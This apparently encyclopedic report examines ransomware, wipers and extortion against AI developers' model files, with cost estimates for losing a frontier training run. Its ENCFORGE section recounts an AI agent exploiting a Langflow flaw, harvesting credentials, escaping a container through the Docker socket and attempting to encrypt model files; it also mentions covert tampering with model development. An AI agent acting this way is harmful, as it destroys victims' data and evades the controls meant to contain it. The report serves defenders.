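# Ransomware, wiper attacks and data extortion against AI developers' model artifacts

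## Model artifacts and the ways to hold them to ransom

A large AI model is a set of files. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, spend months of computing time producing those files, and whoever gains control of the storage that holds them can use them as leverage. The methods come from ordinary cybercrime. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. A wiper destroys data with no working way to recover it, though some wipers display a ransom note. Data extortion is a demand backed by the threat to publish or sell stolen data, with or without encryption. AI developers differ from most victims mainly in their files, which are very large, very expensive to recreate, and directly usable by a thief.

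### What a developer holds

Model artifacts are the files a developer needs or produces when making a model: checkpoints, datasets, code, configurations and training logs. The central artifacts are the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of connections between nodes in a neural network. Someone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

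Training occupies thousands of processors for months, and machines fail during that time. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that training of its Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days, or between eight and nine times a day. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected failures. Developers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state at one moment of training, and restart from the latest one.

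A checkpoint holds much more than the weights needed to run the model. Han and colleagues calculate its size for a common setup, in which the model computes with 16-bit numbers and the Adam algorithm adjusts the weights. For a model with Φ weights, the working copy takes 2Φ bytes. Adam also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight, plus two running averages that summarise each weight's recent corrections. These three sets of numbers, called the optimizer state, each take 4 bytes per weight, or 12Φ bytes together, so the full checkpoint takes 14Φ bytes. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 2 terabytes to run and 14 terabytes, including 12 of optimizer state, to resume training exactly where it stopped.

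According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, a developer who loses only the optimizer state cannot restart training successfully. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints smaller, describes a slightly milder effect, with large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. These accounts can both be right, because a developer left with only the weights still has a working model and can train it further, but training will be unstable at first and will not continue as it would have.

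The seven-to-one ratio also matters for extortion, because a thief who wants to run or publish the trillion-weight model must steal 2 terabytes, while the developer must back up 14 terabytes to be sure it can continue training.

Some artifacts are replaceable, at a price, as long as others survive.

| Artifact | What a developer could rebuild it from | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A complete checkpoint, or else the datasets, code and configurations, plus the computing time | The exact numbers, since a second run normally gives a similar model and not an identical one |
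| Optimizer state | An earlier complete checkpoint, by training forward from it | The computing time in between |
| Datasets | The original sources and suppliers, plus the code that filtered them | Web pages that have since changed or gone, and human judgements that nobody can collect again in the same form |
| Code | Copies on engineers' own machines | Changes that nobody had shared |
| Configurations | Logs, code history and engineers' notes | Settings that nobody wrote down |
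| Training logs | Nothing | The record of that run, since a new run produces only its own log |

The artifacts in these rows depend on each other. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, an analysis of the model-file ransomware ENCFORGE, points out that when the training data sits on the same machine as the model, retraining cannot begin until someone reconstructs the data. The same is true of a search index and the documents it was built from. Clark works for a security vendor, but the point can be accepted without trusting the vendor. A developer who relies on retraining as a fallback needs the datasets and code to survive the attack.

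### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harm to data by which of three properties it damages. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the standard definitions. One property is confidentiality, which means preserving authorised restrictions on who can access and disclose information. A checkpoint loses confidentiality when an intruder copies the file to an outside server. The developer's copy is untouched and the model runs as before, so the theft may go unnoticed.

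Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. It fails when someone alters some of the weights, or swaps in a different checkpoint under the same name, and training continues from that file. Bengio and colleagues discuss a deliberate form of this called tampering, in which an attacker secretly interferes with a model's development so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. They say nobody has yet established how feasible this is in practice.

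Availability means timely and reliable access to information. It fails, for example, when a training job crashes and the engineers cannot open the latest checkpoint.

Ransomware is usually classed as an attack on availability. Cawthra and colleagues treat it as an attack on integrity, because encryption modifies the data and leaves it unusable. Both classifications fit, but treating it as an integrity attack has a practical advantage, because a system that monitors files for unexpected changes can raise an alarm while the encryption is still running.

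### Three levers

An attacker inside a developer's storage can encrypt the artifacts, delete them or threaten to publish them. *A Ransomware Classification Framework Based on File-Deletion and File-Encryption Attack Structures* (2021) distinguishes between the first two, but a single program often does both, encrypting the files and then deleting Windows' automatic snapshots and what remains of the originals.

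**Encryption** lets the attacker sell the victim the key to recover the files. A victim with a recent, intact backup can erase the affected machines, restore the files and ignore the demand, losing only the work done since the backup and the time spent restoring. Without a backup, it still makes sense to keep the encrypted files, because researchers sometimes find a flaw in the malware and police sometimes seize the keys.

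**Deletion** may leave the attacker with nothing to offer in return for payment. An attacker can still use it as leverage by threatening it beforehand, or by copying the files out first and offering to sell them back. An attacker without a copy can also bluff, if the victim believes one exists. The victim can again restore from a backup or, failing that, rebuild as described above.

**The threat to publish** is different because the developer still has every file, and restoring a backup does not affect the attacker's copy. The developer can change any passwords in the stolen code so that the old ones stop working, warn the people whose data has leaked and prepare for the release. But it cannot recall the stolen weights, which will still work even if it retires the model.

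A victim who pays for a promise to destroy a stolen copy cannot test that promise the way they could test a decryption key on an encrypted file.

All of this assumes that the backup survives. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends keeping backups offline because many ransomware variants look for reachable backups and delete or encrypt them. The guide also mentions immutable storage, which prevents data from being changed or deleted before a set date, but warns that misconfiguring it can be costly.

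The copies that developers keep in case hardware fails are poor protection against an intruder. The system that Han and colleagues designed keeps recent updates in the memory of the training machines and their neighbours, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage, which holds the only copy left if a whole rack fails. The design covers software crashes, broken machines and failed racks, but an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to reach the training machines and the remote storage in the same session.

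Each backup also gives attackers another copy to steal, so backing up weights conflicts with developers' efforts to keep them in as few places as possible. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each designed to resist a stronger class of attacker than the last.

### How encryption becomes a ransom

The hard part of holding someone's files to ransom is encrypting them so that only the attacker can reverse it. An early attempt, the AIDS Trojan, failed at this because it scrambled the names of the victim's files with a key stored in the program's own code, where anyone could extract it.

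Young and Yung, two cryptographers, presented the solution at a conference in 1996, and they retell it in Communications of the ACM's *Cryptovirology*. It combines two kinds of encryption, hence the name hybrid encryption:

1. The attacker generates a pair of matching keys. Anything that the public key locks, only the private key can unlock. The public key goes into the malware, and the private key stays with the attacker.
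2. On the victim's machine, the malware generates a random "fast key" and encrypts the files with it. This kind of key, which cryptographers call symmetric, both locks and unlocks.
3. The malware encrypts the fast key with the public key and puts this locked copy in the ransom note. Then it erases the original files and the unlocked fast key.
4. The victim pays and sends the locked copy to the attacker, who opens it with the private key and sends back the fast key. The victim decrypts the files.

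The attacker keeps the private key, so an analyst who reverse-engineers the malware finds only the public key. A victim who pays cannot help other victims decrypt their files, because each victim's symmetric key is random.

The hybrid scheme uses two kinds of key because public-key encryption is slow. *Ransomware in Windows and Android Platforms* (2020) explains that the scheme applies public-key encryption only to the small fast key, however large the files are, which matters when the target is a 14-terabyte checkpoint.

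### When ransomware is really a wiper

Once the malware erases the unlocked fast key in step 3, only the locked copy remains. If the malware never made that copy, or lost it, those few dozen missing bytes make the attack a wiper instead of ransomware. The victim sees the same scrambled files and the same note, but nobody, including the attacker, can recover the files, because the attacker's private key has nothing to unlock and a modern key is infeasible to guess.

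Because the fast key survives, the attacker can still restore the victim's data. Young and Yung recall early critics who thought the scheme gave an attacker nothing beyond what deleting the hard drive would, which would be true if the malware discarded the key.

Ransomware can destroy data by accident. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) analyses VECT 2.0, a ransomware service that its operators offer to other criminals. In any file larger than 128 kilobytes, VECT encrypts four chunks of up to 32 kilobytes each, at the start of the file and at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks. Each chunk gets its own nonce, a random value that decryption requires alongside the key. Each nonce overwrites the previous one in memory, and the program saves only the last, so three of the four chunks cannot be recovered even with the key.

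Check Point Research concludes that VECT is in practice a wiper for almost any file that matters. That seems fair for databases and disk images, but it may overstate the damage to weights a little, because Check Point's own analysis shows that everything outside four chunks stays unencrypted. The three lost chunks total 96 kilobytes, or about 49,000 16-bit numbers, in a file that may hold billions. The first chunk often includes the index that ordinary software needs to open the file, but a developer with another file of the same layout might be able to rebuild the index and salvage most of the rest. This estimate is based on arithmetic, not a tested recovery, and a real checkpoint consists of many files, each with its own lost chunks.

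Coveware (2025), a firm that helps ransomware victims, found a flaw similar to VECT's in the Obscura ransomware, which left large files without the footer needed to decrypt them. Both flaws affect large files, and model files are among the largest a company has. The flaws also undermine the common precaution of asking the attacker to decrypt a sample before paying. Small files encrypted by VECT can be decrypted, so a small sample would not show whether the checkpoints can be recovered. Coveware advises victims to examine the encrypted files before they decide anything. It sells a tool for this, but the advice holds without it.

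### Double extortion

TechTarget's *What is double extortion ransomware?* describes how attacks that relied on encryption alone often failed because victims could restore their systems from backups. Ransomware gangs responded by stealing a copy of the data before encrypting it. A victim who restores from backup still faces a second demand, to keep the stolen files private. CISA calls this combination double extortion. It became much more common from 2019, according to TechTarget's *Updated 'StopRansomware Guide' warns of shifting tactics*, and some groups have since dropped the encryption and rely on theft alone.

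This shift is bad for AI developers. Good backups make encryption and deletion much less effective as threats, but the threat of publication still works on a well-prepared victim. An attacker who only steals data also doesn't need working encryption software and can't make a mistake like VECT's.

### What the attackers want

Criminals who want money have some reason to hand over working keys, since future victims will not pay a gang whose keys never work. But VECT's operators promised access to every registered member of a criminal forum, and an affiliate who joins that way has little reputation to protect, which weakens the incentive.

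A state that wants the model itself has every reason to copy the weights quietly, because a ransom demand would alert the developer. If it instead wants a rival to fall behind, it will try to destroy the rival's model, and a ransom note is useful as a disguise, so paying the ransom achieves nothing.

Activists want attention or a change in what the developer does. They may publish stolen artifacts without demanding anything, or demand something other than money, which the company cannot meet with an insurance payout.

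Insiders are defined by their position, and they may have any of the motives above or a grievance. An employee or contractor already has valid credentials and may know where the backups are. Cawthra and colleagues list malicious insiders and honest mistakes alongside ransomware as causes of damaged data. If an engineer deletes the wrong storage folder, the checkpoints are lost just as they would be in an attack, and the developer needs the same backup to recover them.

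## ENCFORGE, the 2026 ransomware written for model files

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig published two reports on an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. The attacker handed most of the work to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results. In the first campaign the agent held a company's database to ransom. In the second it brought ENCFORGE, a ransomware program whose target list includes checkpoints, weights and training datasets. Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, wrote both reports, and nearly everything publicly known about ENCFORGE comes from him.

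### A database encrypted with a lost key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the first campaign, which began on an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. Older versions of Langflow have a flaw that lets anyone run code on the server without logging in. CISA had added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, more than a year before the attack.

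The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, including keys for AI providers and cloud accounts. It also found a storage service that still accepted the default password, and listed its contents. One folder held machine-learning artifacts, but the agent concentrated on configuration files and credentials.

It then attacked a separate server running a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores the settings of a company's other software. The agent encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. After that it deleted entire databases. Its code included a comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

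The agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. The attacker therefore had no key to sell, which makes this a wiper with a ransom note. The encryption algorithm is an ordinary one that the key would have reversed. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, a tracker of ransomware families, also classes the attack as effectively a wiper, but wrongly blames the algorithm.

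Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. But the code he published shows that the agent included the key in the command it sent to the database, so there is a small chance of recovery: a server configured to log every command might still have a copy of the key.

### The return with ENCFORGE

After Sysdig published its first report, the attacker came back to the same Langflow server and used the same flaw. The agent again collected credentials and tried them on internal databases.

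It was running inside a container, which normally isolates a program from the rest of the machine. But this container had access to the Docker socket, the control channel for the software that manages containers. Clark explains that a program with this access can start a new container that reaches every file on the host machine. He adds that Langflow does not need the access, so a defender can safely remove it and treat any attempt to create a container as a warning sign.

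The agent tried to download ENCFORGE but failed, possibly because it requested the wrong filename. When Sysdig's researchers later retrieved the program from the attacker's server, its name began with a dot, and requesting it without the dot returned an error.

The agent then wrote a series of scripts to get out of the container. The last one contained all the remaining steps: copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a trial scan that encrypts nothing, start the real encryption, and count the encrypted files.

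The last script copies ENCFORGE from the folder where the download had failed, and Clark does not explain how the program got there. If it was still missing, the later steps had nothing to run. He also does not publish the count of encrypted files. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the deployment succeeded on the second attempt, which is more than the evidence shows. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) concludes only that the agent attempted a live encryption.

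The two accounts also differ on the fix. Clark recommends Langflow 1.3.0 or later, which closes the flaw the agent used. The Hacker News has newer and better advice, recommending at least 1.9.1 because CISA has since listed two more exploited flaws in Langflow.

### What ENCFORGE looks for

ENCFORGE selects files by extension. Its list of about 180 extensions covers most of the formats developers use to store models and data.

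| Format | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoints | Weights, often with the optimizer state needed to resume training |
| SafeTensors | Weights, in a format designed to be safe to load |
| GGUF | Weights, usually compressed, for running a model on one's own machine |
| FAISS indices | An index for searching documents or images by similarity |
| Parquet datasets | Large tables of training data |

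Clark takes this list as the clearest sign that the author designed ENCFORGE for AI systems and did not adapt a general-purpose program, but a general ransomware program with AI formats added would look much the same. The 22 model and data formats he names make up about one in eight entries on the list, and some are common outside AI. The other extensions he names include Apple office documents and password stores, and the program also contains instructions for closing Outlook and Word.

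ENCFORGE's help text is better evidence that its author expected to find models. It explains how an attacker can add file types, and its examples are an old format for model weights and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model for a particular task. An author thinking mainly of office documents would be unlikely to choose those examples.

Like VECT, ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which saves time on large ones. It first closes any program that has the file open. If interrupted, it can restart without encrypting the same file twice. It deletes itself when it finishes.

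### How much the agent did on its own

Clark bases his case for an AI agent on several kinds of evidence, and they are not equally strong.

The attack code was full of plain-language comments explaining why each target mattered, even in commands meant to run only once. People rarely annotate throwaway commands, but language models often do. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it ran the attack, since a person could have pasted in code from a chatbot.

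The speed of the corrections is harder to explain that way. In the first campaign, the agent created an administrator account but failed to log in to it. Clark reports that 31 seconds later, a 15-line correction deleted the broken account and created its password by a different method. In the second campaign, the agent got from its first escape script to the final version in 5 minutes and 24 seconds (5 minutes and 27 seconds by the times in Clark's table). Clark's timeline lists seven versions, the closest two 22 seconds apart, and he says that each fixed a specific failure in the one before. Someone could send prepared scripts that quickly, but could hardly have prepared corrections for errors that had only just appeared.

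Clark also reports that the agent read text planted on the target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the strongest evidence, but he publishes neither the text nor the action, so outsiders cannot judge it.

Clark cannot tell whether the attacker controls the payment address or the agent included it by mistake. The address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin.

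Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a human set up the servers, chose the victim and started the operation. The agent also already had a database password when the attack began, which suggests that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in. Sysdig's description of the attack as driven "end-to-end" by a model can therefore only refer to carrying it out. Some later summaries miss this distinction. Brandefense, another security company, lists as one sign of autonomy that the agent discovered its target during the operation, but Clark said that a human chose it.

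Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks the human behind the first campaign looks like an amateur. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him pointing out that the attacker let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. This is a fair description of that campaign, but ENCFORGE corrects the mistake, so the attacker either learned from it or obtained better software within weeks.

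An amateur who can run such an attack is arguably more worrying than an expert. Clark says that none of the techniques was new and that the agent's contribution was to chain them together. If attackers can do this with little effort, they can try to exploit old flaws in many more neglected servers, including experimental servers that AI teams set up quickly and forget to update.

It is less clear how much time this leaves for a response. In ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, says defenders now have seconds instead of hours between the first warning and serious damage. In the ENCFORGE session, they would have had more than five minutes between the first escape script and the attempted encryption. That is enough time for an automatic system to cut off the server, but probably not for an engineer who has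 to wake up and read the alert.

### Whether a victim could recover the files

Clark writes that encrypted AI model artifacts, unlike the files that ransomware usually targets, "cannot be restored after they are wiped". Mascellino's (2026) headline, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, also uses the word "wipe". The term fits the first campaign, which involved no models, better than it fits ENCFORGE.

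ENCFORGE uses the hybrid scheme described in the previous section, with a 2048-bit RSA public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files. Clark notes this change when comparing the two campaigns.

An offline backup would also work, because weights are files and can be restored like any others. Clark recommends offline or immutable snapshots of models in the same report, and near the end he makes the milder claim that companies "often" cannot restore their models. That is plausible for companies that back up their databases but not their models. He is also right that a backup restores a model only as it was when last copied, so a company may still lose weeks of training.

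Paying the ransom may not recover the files. Nobody has published a successful decryption of files locked by ENCFORGE, and VECT showed that a sound design can still have a fatal programming error. A victim should preserve the encrypted files and the ransom notes before erasing the machine. ENCFORGE cannot send anything over a network, so the encrypted copy of the key must be somewhere on the victim's disks, and destroying it would make even the attacker's private key useless.

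ENCFORGE uses AES in counter mode, which turns a key and a starting value into a long stream of random-looking bytes and combines the stream with the file. If ENCFORGE reuses the same key and starting value for several files, a victim who has the original of one can work out part of the stream and use it to decrypt parts of the others. AI companies often have such originals because many of their models began as public downloads. Clark does not describe how ENCFORGE chooses its starting values, so an analyst would need to examine the encrypted files to see whether it has this weakness.

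The ransom note gives victims seven days to make contact, after which the attacker threatens to delete their decryption key. Victims have reason to doubt the threat, because if one private key serves everyone attacked with the same build, the attacker could no longer expect payment from the others after deleting it. The threat is more credible if the attacker creates a new key pair for each victim, as the note claims. This is possible, since ENCFORGE refers to a companion program for generating keys.

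### The estimated cost of rebuilding a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding one encrypted model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000. The figure covers rented processors for several training runs and the engineers who manage them. He says a single run is relatively cheap, and that the cost comes from the many experiments and hours of labour needed to reach a usable result.

This estimate comes from a company that sells tools for detecting such attacks. Clark gives no model size, processor hours or salaries that would let anyone check it. The report opens with a higher figure, "upwards of $500,000" for training a single model, and closes by warning that the ransom could cost millions, although the ransom note gives no price. The range is still believable, since a few engineers working for several months could cost that much before they rented any processors.

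The estimate is for a fine-tuned model, which a company makes by training an existing model on its own data. If the existing model is public, the company can download it again and repeat only its own training. A frontier developer who loses the files of a full training run has no public copy to start from, so replacing them would cost far more.

Clark warns that companies often keep several models on shared storage, where one run of ENCFORGE could encrypt them all. Models trained on the same data can share much of the work of rebuilding, so the total may be less than his estimate multiplied by the number of models. The training data matters more than the number of models, because retraining cannot start without it.

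Backups cost little compared with these sums. LoRA adapters, which the help text gives as an example of a worthwhile target, are usually small enough to copy many times. In SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, says companies must be able to recover more than the models themselves, including training and evaluation data, search indices, and the records that show where a model came from. A company that restores its weights but not those records may have a working model whose origin it can no longer verify.

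### Why the missing exfiltration code matters

Sysdig found nothing in ENCFORGE that could copy files to the attacker, and no website for publishing stolen data. The program can only encrypt, so a victim with a complete offline copy can refuse to pay without worrying that the attacker will release the model. For a developer whose weights are secret, this is much better than the double extortion many ransomware groups practise.

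The missing code also limits what ENCFORGE can encrypt. It cannot connect to cloud storage, so it can reach only files that the host machine can open directly, including those on attached shared drives. Checkpoints in separate object storage would normally be out of reach.

All of this applies to the program but may not apply to the attacker. The agent had its own connection to the server and had already collected cloud credentials, so it could have copied or deleted files without ENCFORGE. Clark reports no evidence that it stole data in this session. A victim would still need to replace every password and key the agent could have read, and check outgoing traffic logs before assuming the weights are safe.

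### Whether anyone has lost a model

No named company has reported losing a model to ENCFORGE, and the one known attack may not have had a real victim.

The Langflow server appears to have been a honeypot, a decoy that Sysdig used to record attacks, though Clark never calls it one. Clark's first report mentions the planted text and says that a stolen file landed inside a "jail", where the system recorded it as a captured artifact. The server also still had the original flaw when the attacker returned, after Sysdig had published a report on the first break-in. A real company that knew about the attack would probably have fixed the flaw by then.

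Clark describes the database in the first campaign as another organisation's production server and removes the names of its customer databases from the code he publishes. CyberScoop and ITPro report that Sysdig did not identify the victim. Most likely, one real organisation lost its settings and databases, but Sysdig saw the attack from the Langflow server, and the victim has not publicly confirmed the damage.

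The Hacker News found one observed session of ENCFORGE, with no named organisation and no count of victims. Clark suspects a wider campaign because the agent labelled this run as if it were one of several machines in Google's cloud. The label is weak evidence of a campaign, because it could equally be the first and only entry in a list.

Other accounts add little, since ManageEngine describes the same two campaigns and Brandefense also relies on Sysdig's findings. There may have been other attacks that were never made public, because companies often keep extortion quiet. Common threat-intelligence tools did not recognise ENCFORGE when Sysdig first analysed it, so an earlier victim might not have known what had encrypted its files.

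## The cost of losing a frontier training run's files

Few developers publish enough about a training run for an outsider to work out what losing it would cost. Meta did for Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that it released in July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the run's hardware, storage and interruptions. The run is small by 2026 standards, but the method used here also works for larger ones.

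### The size of the files

At 2 bytes per weight, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. Notebookcheck reported the released model as 750 gigabytes, which is about the same size counted in binary gigabytes. A complete checkpoint, at the 14 bytes per weight explained earlier, takes up about 5.7 terabytes.

The larger figure, 5.7 terabytes, is a calculation, but Meta's paper allows a rough check. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. Divided evenly among them, 5.7 terabytes is about 350 megabytes per GPU, which is within that range. The check is weak because the range would also allow a total of 65 terabytes.

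Storage space is no reason to keep only a few checkpoints. Meta's training storage held 240 petabytes, enough for more than 40,000 checkpoints of this size, and could write 2 terabytes a second, so saving one would take about three seconds. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that 360 checkpoints were saved from one run of a smaller open model. Saving 360 Llama checkpoints would take about 2 petabytes, less than 1% of Meta's storage.

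### The loss as a sum

The loss can be written as

L = h × p + D + S + V

where

- h is the number of GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) needed to get back from the last surviving checkpoint to where the developer was,
- p is the price of a GPU-hour,
- D is the cost of rebuilding lost data,
- S is the cost of staff time,
- V is the value of the delay.

Only h has a published figure. Meta states in its model card that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, and that training all three Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million. Notebookcheck attributes the 39.3 million to the 405B model alone, which overstates that model's GPU-hours by more than a quarter.

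Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the general rate for renting an H100 at about $2 an hour and uses a range of $1.50 to $3 for a run in 2024. At $2, the full Llama run cost an estimated $62 million, and the range gives $46 million to $93 million. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Llama 3, which implies about $54 million for Llama, within that range.

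Meta owned its cluster, so it probably paid less than the rental price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cost estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on the cost of the developer's own hardware. The rental price is still the better measure of a loss when GPUs are scarce, because hardware repeating an old run cannot train a new model or be rented out.

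GPUs were scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in the price of renting an H100 for a year, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites market data for a 35% rise since January. If the price started at $2 an hour, repeating the Llama run would now cost about $85 million. Developers therefore cannot assume that a second run will be cheaper because the hardware is older.

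### Losing the newest checkpoints

Ordinary hardware failures cost little. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's computing cluster, describes a system that saves the weights and optimizer state about every five minutes, so a failure erases at most about five minutes of training. On a cluster the size of Meta's, that is about 1,400 GPU-hours, or less than $3,000.

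An attacker who destroys many recent checkpoints together can greatly increase the amount of training the developer has to repeat. Each lost day of training on 16,384 GPUs costs about $790,000, so the loss depends mostly on the age of the newest surviving checkpoint.

Developers may have older checkpoints on different hardware. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes how ByteCheckpoint moves a checkpoint from solid-state drives to slower hard disks once engineers have evaluated it and found nothing wrong with the training. An intruder who damaged only the solid-state drives would leave the older checkpoints intact. ByteCheckpoint does this to free up fast storage, though, and an administrator's account may well have access to both kinds of drive.

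Suppose the newest surviving checkpoint is a week old and the datasets are intact, so D is zero. The developer has to repeat 2.75 million GPU-hours of work, which costs $5.5 million. A team of 100 people who each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, would add about $1 million for the week. The team size and the cost per person are guesses, but the team would have little unusual work to do, since Meta's engineers had to make a significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days of training.

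The final checkpoints are harder to replace than this suggests. Meta produced its finished pre-trained model by averaging several checkpoints from the last stage of the run. If an attacker had destroyed some of them and left the last one, Meta would still have had a good model, but not the one it intended to build on.

### Losing every checkpoint

If every checkpoint is gone but the data and code survive, the developer must repeat the whole run, which would take 30.84 million GPU-hours and cost about $62 million. That is more than 100 times the top of Sysdig's range for rebuilding a fine-tuned model. The run would last at least 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The GPU-hour total probably includes some time for failures, because the calculations alone would take only about 26 million GPU-hours at the speeds Meta reports. If the attacker also destroyed the two smaller Llama models, retraining them would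 add $17 million.

The second run would be easier to manage because the engineers would already know which settings work. Meta's run was also very stable, and nobody had to step in to correct the model's learning.

The training after the main run is harder to repeat exactly. Meta put the model through six rounds of it, based partly on human judgements. In each round, people compared answers from the latest versions of the model and marked which they preferred. In this case those judgements survive and the developer can reuse them, but they would fit the new model less well because they concern the old model's answers. For that reason, Meta relied mainly on the most recent comparisons in one stage of this training.

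The same team of 100 would cost about $11 million over 78 days, for a total of roughly $73 million before counting the delay.

If an attack destroys every checkpoint, the loss grows from almost nothing on the first day of a run to the full cost of the run on the last. Timing matters much less when some checkpoints survive, because losing a week of training costs about the same at any point in the run.

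### Losing the data and logs as well

The datasets are hard to price. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources. A developer could collect and filter much, but not all, of this text again. Most of the data for the later training came from models, so a developer with a surviving model could generate similar data. Paid annotators would have to redo the human judgements. No published figure covers all this, so the estimate here uses guesses of $20 million and six months.

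The logs may be worth more than the data because they record what the developer tried before the final run, including what failed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) breaks down the computing bills of three AI companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of that. The remaining $4.5 billion, roughly, went to experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of research and development computing spending.

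These shares are uncertain. Epoch AI says the OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Part of the research spending was spread over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed this meant two. Its figure for the final runs is also an estimate. The general pattern is more reliable than any one percentage because it also appears at the two Chinese companies, whose spending figures come from their stock-market filings.

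At OpenAI's ratio, a developer spends about $9.40 on other research computing for every dollar it spends on a final run. For Llama's $62 million, that would be about $580 million, or about $210 million at MiniMax's ratio. Neither figure is a good estimate of the logs' value, because a developer that lost them would not have to repeat all the research. Its researchers would remember the main results, the surviving model or code would reflect many of them, and some of the research was for future models. Denain and Wu make a similar point about competitors, who can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost once they know what works.

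An idea that failed may be recorded only in a log, so if the log is lost, a new researcher could spend weeks testing the idea again. Settings that worked are easier to recover because they appear in any copy of the final run's configuration file.

Even successful experiments lose detail when only a summary survives. Before choosing the size of Llama 3 405B, Meta trained a series of small models, with between 40 million and 16 billion weights, to find the best balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. It then fitted a formula to the results:

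N = A × C^α

Here C is the total number of calculations in the run and N is the best number of training tokens. Meta gives A as 0.29 and α as 0.53, and says the formula suggests 16.55 trillion tokens for its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. But the published values give only about 10.5 trillion, more than a third less. Rounding explains part of the gap, since a small change in α has a large effect, but not all of it. Someone with the original logs could refit the formula to find the correct values, which could only be guessed from the paper. A wrong guess would probably not ruin the model, because Meta found that small changes in the balance between model size and training tokens have fairly little effect on large models.

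The largest of those small runs used 10²² calculations, which would cost about $14,000 at the speed of the main run. Repeating any one experiment is therefore affordable, and the harm from losing the logs depends on how many experiments there were and how long it would take to rerun them all.

If the developer had to repeat a tenth of its earlier research, which is a guess, the computing would cost another $58 million at OpenAI's ratio, nearly as much as the final run. The staff cost would also rise, because researchers and data engineers would have to join the training team. It would be about $71 million for 200 people working through the six months of rebuilding and the 78 days of training.

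| Cost | Newest week of checkpoints lost | All checkpoints lost | Checkpoints, data and logs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | $5.5 million | $62 million | $62 million |
| Repeating experiments | None | None | $58 million (guess) |
| Rebuilding data | None | None | $20 million (guess) |
| Staff | $1 million (guess) | $11 million (guess) | $71 million (guess) |
| Total before the delay | $6.5 million | $73 million | $211 million |
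| Length of the delay | 7 days | 78 days | About 260 days (guess) |

The guesses make up less than a sixth of the total when only checkpoints are lost, but about 70% when the data and logs are also lost. A developer that had to repeat half of its experiments would spend $290 million on those alone. Research staff make up about a third of the cost in the last column, compared with the 29% to 49% of development cost that Epoch AI found for four earlier models.

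Salaries may also understate what staff time is worth, because people rebuilding an old model are not working on the next one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. A company does not lose that much when one engineer spends a year on repairs, but both averages are far above the $500,000 assumed here.

### The value of the delay

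The delay could cost more than everything else combined, and it is the hardest cost to estimate. Meta lets people download Llama for free, so a late release would not have cost it sales of the model, but a company that sells access to its models could lose sales during the delay.

SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion, or about $68 million a day, roughly a quarter later. If a new model would have raised that revenue by 10%, each day without it would cost nearly $7 million in sales, or about $530 million over 78 days. That is more than seven times the cost of repeating a run like Llama's, including staff.

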